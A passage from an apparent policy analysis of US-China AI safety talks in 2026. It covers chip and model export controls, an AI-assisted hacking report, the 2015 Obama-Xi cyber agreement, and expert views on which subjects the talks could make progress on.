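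BIS (2026) presented the rule as closing a gap in existing controls, but Beijing saw it as a new restriction. Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". On 17 November, the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also asked for consultation, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The ministry said the rule ran counter to understandings between the two leaders. The published agreements on AI do not mention chips, so it may have meant the wider trade truce.

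Beijing has carried out a threat like this before. In September 2025 Washington extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China responded the next month with broad controls on rare earths. Both sides then suspended their measures.

The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the November rule, so Bessent's department helped restrict Chinese access to computing power while he was preparing to discuss AI safety with the Chinese. Rush Doshi, who handled China policy on Biden's National Security Council, wrote in a post quoted by VOA that the controversy around Jensen Huang had driven the rule. Huang, who had been the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls, had resigned as head of Nvidia earlier that month. If Doshi is right, the rule's timing is weak evidence of what Washington thought of the AI talks.

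The summit went ahead, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that, according to the Chinese summary, both sides promised more cooperation on AI. American media reported that Trump had put off tougher chip limits. When reporters asked him about the divisions in his administration, he said, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there". He probably held back more because of the tariff truce than because of the AI dialogue.

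The rule and the scandal at Nvidia may have done more damage to the officials' session due later in the month. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that AI safety talks had probably become less likely, because Beijing saw an internal fight in Washington and did not know whom to talk to. This is one analyst's view, but it would help explain why neither government has announced that the session took place.

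### China's limits on its own models

Beijing had been considering controls on its AI exports for months before the chip rule. The Straits Times reported that by early July the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's best models, including open ones (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026).

Washington had done something similar in June, when it barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reports that the ban led to temporary shutdowns worldwide because nobody could instantly verify where users were. Washington later eased the limits on Fable. MacCarthy and Schonander, who support the talks, called the episode a "debacle" for American AI policy.

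On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its parameters, if it met any one of three tests, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations
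- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a public measure such as performance, usage or safety.

As of 20 October, no released Chinese model appeared to have met the first test. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four recent models met the second, among them Moonshot's Kimi K3. The third is much vaguer, because rankings often differ on which models are best.

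Under the draft, technology that is already public would not need a licence, and foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). For example, Moonshot might need permission to let foreigners download a successor to Kimi K3, but not to let them chat with it. Beijing has also promised automatic licences for some open-source exports, which could make the rule fairly light. The ministries took comments until 15 November, and in the meantime companies had to register such exports in advance.

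The number in the first test came from the US government. Biden used it in his 2023 executive order on AI, and his administration used it again in a January 2025 rule that would have required licences for exporting the parameters of some models. The Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule and formally abolished most of it in the same November document that restricted remote access to chips. China proposed its own licences for model exports just as the US was dropping this requirement.

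China's Commerce Ministry justified the draft by citing the risk that non-state actors would use AI to attack infrastructure and the need to keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Bessent has named the same dangers. Protecting China's commercial secrets was plainly another motive, since the draft also covers chip designs, solar modules and gene therapies.

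The draft export ban seems to have changed what Chinese companies release. In November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities. Tencent removed some of these abilities from its Hy4 model before release. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing its parameters.

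The draft may not be the only reason. The American security company CrowdStrike had said in October that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, which is bad publicity for any Chinese developer. Z.ai had reviewed the security of its GLM-5.3 model and warned organisations about flaws before publishing the model in August, two months before the draft. A company can also remove a function from its export version and keep it in the version it sells at home.

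Still, this is one of the clearest recent changes in how Chinese companies handle a risk that also worries Washington. It followed a Chinese proposal rather than a promise made in the dialogue. Beijing was willing to propose limits itself but has shown no sign of giving Americans a say over which models Chinese companies release.

### The hacking report of 4 December

On 4 December The New York Times reported that American officials suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to break into several agencies' systems, including networks used by the CIA and the FBI. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied the accusation, said that China cracks down on hacking, and called for new international rules on cybersecurity, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*.

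Artex automates much of an intrusion, from finding weak points to copying data out. The FBI had warned about it on 13 November, saying some intruders had gained privileged access to a network in less than three hours, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*.

The public evidence against China is thin. The FBI did not mention the agency breaches in its alert or blame China for them. Microsoft found that a China-aligned group used Artex against hundreds of organisations, but the tool is open source, so another group could have attacked the agencies. The accusation therefore depends on unnamed officials, who may well have secret evidence. The officials have not said how much the hackers took, and the Associated Press reported that the CIA breach involved no classified information.

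Trump did not seem very troubled. "We spy on China, they spy on us," he told Fox News, adding that he thought the Americans did it better.

By early November, researchers had found over 1,600 Artex control consoles exposed on the internet, which may be the more worrying fact for the AI talks. Criminals can use the tool as easily as spies can, which supports Bessent's case for talking about non-state hackers. But American officials will be reluctant to discuss their defences with a government they suspect of using the same tool against them.

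### Rivalry as evidence about the talks

As far as the published agreements show, neither government has promised the other to stop any of these actions, so they don't necessarily mean the talks are failing. In September they agreed to exchange views and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The closest earlier promise is one that Presidents Barack Obama and Xi made in 2015 about stealing commercial secrets by hacking.

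| Conduct in 2026 | September 2026 agreements on AI | 2015 promise on commercial hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation by Chinese companies | Not covered | Arguable; it would depend on whether this is theft and whether Beijing knowingly supported it |
| US rule on renting chips | Not covered | Not covered |
| Chinese draft on exporting models | Not covered | Not covered |
| Breach of US agencies | Probably not covered, because it was deliberate | Not covered, because the targets were government agencies |

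The two governments have also not agreed to slow AI development. Trump said after the September summit that the United States would not slow down, and in Shenzhen he opposed global regulation. China has not refused as bluntly. Xie Feng, its ambassador in Washington, said before the May summit that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", according to aisafetychina. He was asking for more care about safety, which does not require slowing down. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, up to five times the size at which the Chinese draft would require an export licence.

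It is also impossible to know what would have happened without the talks. Washington might have imposed the tougher chip limits that Trump postponed, and Beijing might have cut off rare earths in reply, or nothing might have been different. Supporters therefore cannot credit the talks with preventing a trade war, and critics cannot blame them for a hacking campaign that might have happened anyway.

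Conduct that the agreements cover is a better test. For example, if an American company's AI agent shut down a Chinese hospital, and the US government knew but sent no warning through an open channel, the agreement would have failed to serve its only purpose.

### The 2015 agreement on cyber theft

The agreement between Obama and Xi is the precedent whose effects have been measured best. On 25 September 2015, after years of American complaints, the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. They did not rule out ordinary espionage against governments. They also set up regular talks on cybercrime and a hotline, so the package was fairly similar to the one of September 2026.

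In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that 72 groups it believed worked in China or for Chinese interests had broken into networks 262 times since early 2013. The targets were in the United States and 25 other countries. Break-ins had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years, but FireEye still saw 13 of the groups break into company networks in the nine months or so after the agreement.

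The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have caused the early part of it. FireEye pointed to several other causes. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hackers under tighter central control, and his campaign against corruption made it riskier for officers to steal secrets for private profit. The US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies in May 2014, and the Obama administration was openly considering sanctions in the summer of 2015.

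The steepest drop came that summer, just before the agreement. The threat of sanctions may have caused it, in which case the agreement only recorded the result. Or Beijing, which was negotiating at the time, may have cut back to prepare for a promise it expected to make. The count alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

FireEye could also count only the break-ins it found. If fewer but more skilled Chinese groups had been stealing as much as before, the number would still have fallen. CrowdStrike, which watched different networks, reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into American technology and drug companies the day after the presidents' announcement.

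The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that hacking had dropped dramatically after 2015 but that China was by then well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two men with working with China's Ministry of State Security to steal from dozens of technology companies. By then relations had worsened and a trade war was under way. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither side trusts the other to judge whether a hacker intended to help companies.

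The effect of an AI agreement would be harder to measure than a change in break-ins at companies, which outsiders can find and count. They cannot count "human control" of AI, or the warnings that one government should have sent the other and did not. To know whether an agreement works, the two governments need to choose something countable, such as incidents in which an AI agent enters another country's networks without permission. They should start counting well before they sign and continue for several years. A count that began on the day of the 2015 announcement would have missed most of the fall in break-ins.

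Even a good count might be one-sided. American companies can count suspicious requests to their models to judge whether Chinese distillation has declined, but Chinese officials could not check the figure, and they deny that such distillation is wrong. It would be better for one organisation in each country to count the same public incidents by the same rules.

### What former negotiators expect

Before the September 2026 summit, Kimmel polled people who had taken part in official US-China dialogues under Obama, Trump and Biden, and a second group who take part in unofficial dialogues on AI safety. He asked them to rate each of 12 topics from 1 to 5 on how likely official talks were to make meaningful progress on it, and again on how much it mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

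Former negotiators and participants in unofficial dialogues both thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former negotiators gave only two topics better than even odds. One was nuclear risk, which Biden and Xi had already addressed in Lima. The other was using new AI models to find and repair flaws in open-source software, which companies in both countries rely on. The dialogue participants were more hopeful about nearly every topic.

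When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, nuclear risk again did well. So did chemical and biological weapons, biosecurity controls on models, and threats from non-state actors, where he thinks the two governments' interests generally align and specialists can have a technical discussion.

The poll measures expectations, and the people who answered have reasons to be optimistic or pessimistic. Former negotiators have sat through many failed talks, while people who attend unofficial dialogues presumably think dialogue is useful. Few people can have either kind of experience, so a few answers could move an average. The negotiators also learned what Beijing would accept before any model could do what Mythos does, and Chinese officials may have become more worried since.

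The result on software flaws also warrants some caution. Kimmel acknowledges that repairing flaws together would require close cooperation, and whoever finds a flaw first can use it for spying before reporting it. A joint statement of principles would be much easier to reach but would not repair any flaws.

### Whether the talks are worth holding

Some American critics think Beijing uses talks to gain time. Kimmel explains their argument that long negotiations delay changes to the status quo, which usually suits China. Trump's decision to postpone the tougher chip limits before Shenzhen is some evidence for this. But Washington issued the rule on rented chips the same week, so the talks did not constrain it much. Ending the AI dialogue would probably not have changed Trump's calculation either, since he would still have wanted a pleasant summit and a tariff deal.

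A related worry is that China will learn too much from the talks. An American tester who explains how to get dangerous answers out of a model is also explaining how to misuse it. The risk is real, but the Americans can decide what to say in a meeting, and they have much less control over what Chinese companies learn by questioning American models. If the agencies are right about distillation, those companies have already had millions of exchanges with the models, and a day of talks would add little.

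Supporters reply that Washington needs to learn about Chinese risks as well. The Carnegie Endowment expects Chinese models to soon match the abilities that caused alarm in Mythos. American testers can now download most Chinese models, but that may become harder if Beijing starts requiring licenses to export the best ones, or if other companies follow Alibaba and keep their parameters private. Washington would then have to ask about models it can now examine for itself, which would make the talks more useful.

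As far as outsiders can see, Washington has learned little from the talks so far. After Geneva, Sullivan and Remler disagreed about whether the Chinese doubted the danger or were bargaining. A few more meetings might have settled that. After each session, American officials could ask whether they had heard anything they could not have found in a Chinese company's technical paper.

Some hope only that narrow technical work can continue while the two countries compete over everything else. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", which it describes as modest and pragmatic. Kimmel suggests a working group on one or two subjects, starting with simple exchanges of information. He would leave export controls to the economic channels and accept that the two sides will never agree on censorship.

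The events of late 2026 partly support this hope. The first AI session took place less than two weeks after the distillation charges, and the working group on farm trade met the week after the chip rule. But when Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, Beijing suspended climate talks along with the military ones, although climate has nothing to do with Taiwan. Talks on a narrow subject seem more likely to survive economic disputes than a political crisis. AI specialists might prepare for the next crisis by exchanging as much as they can in writing, so that each side can keep using the methods even if the meetings stop.
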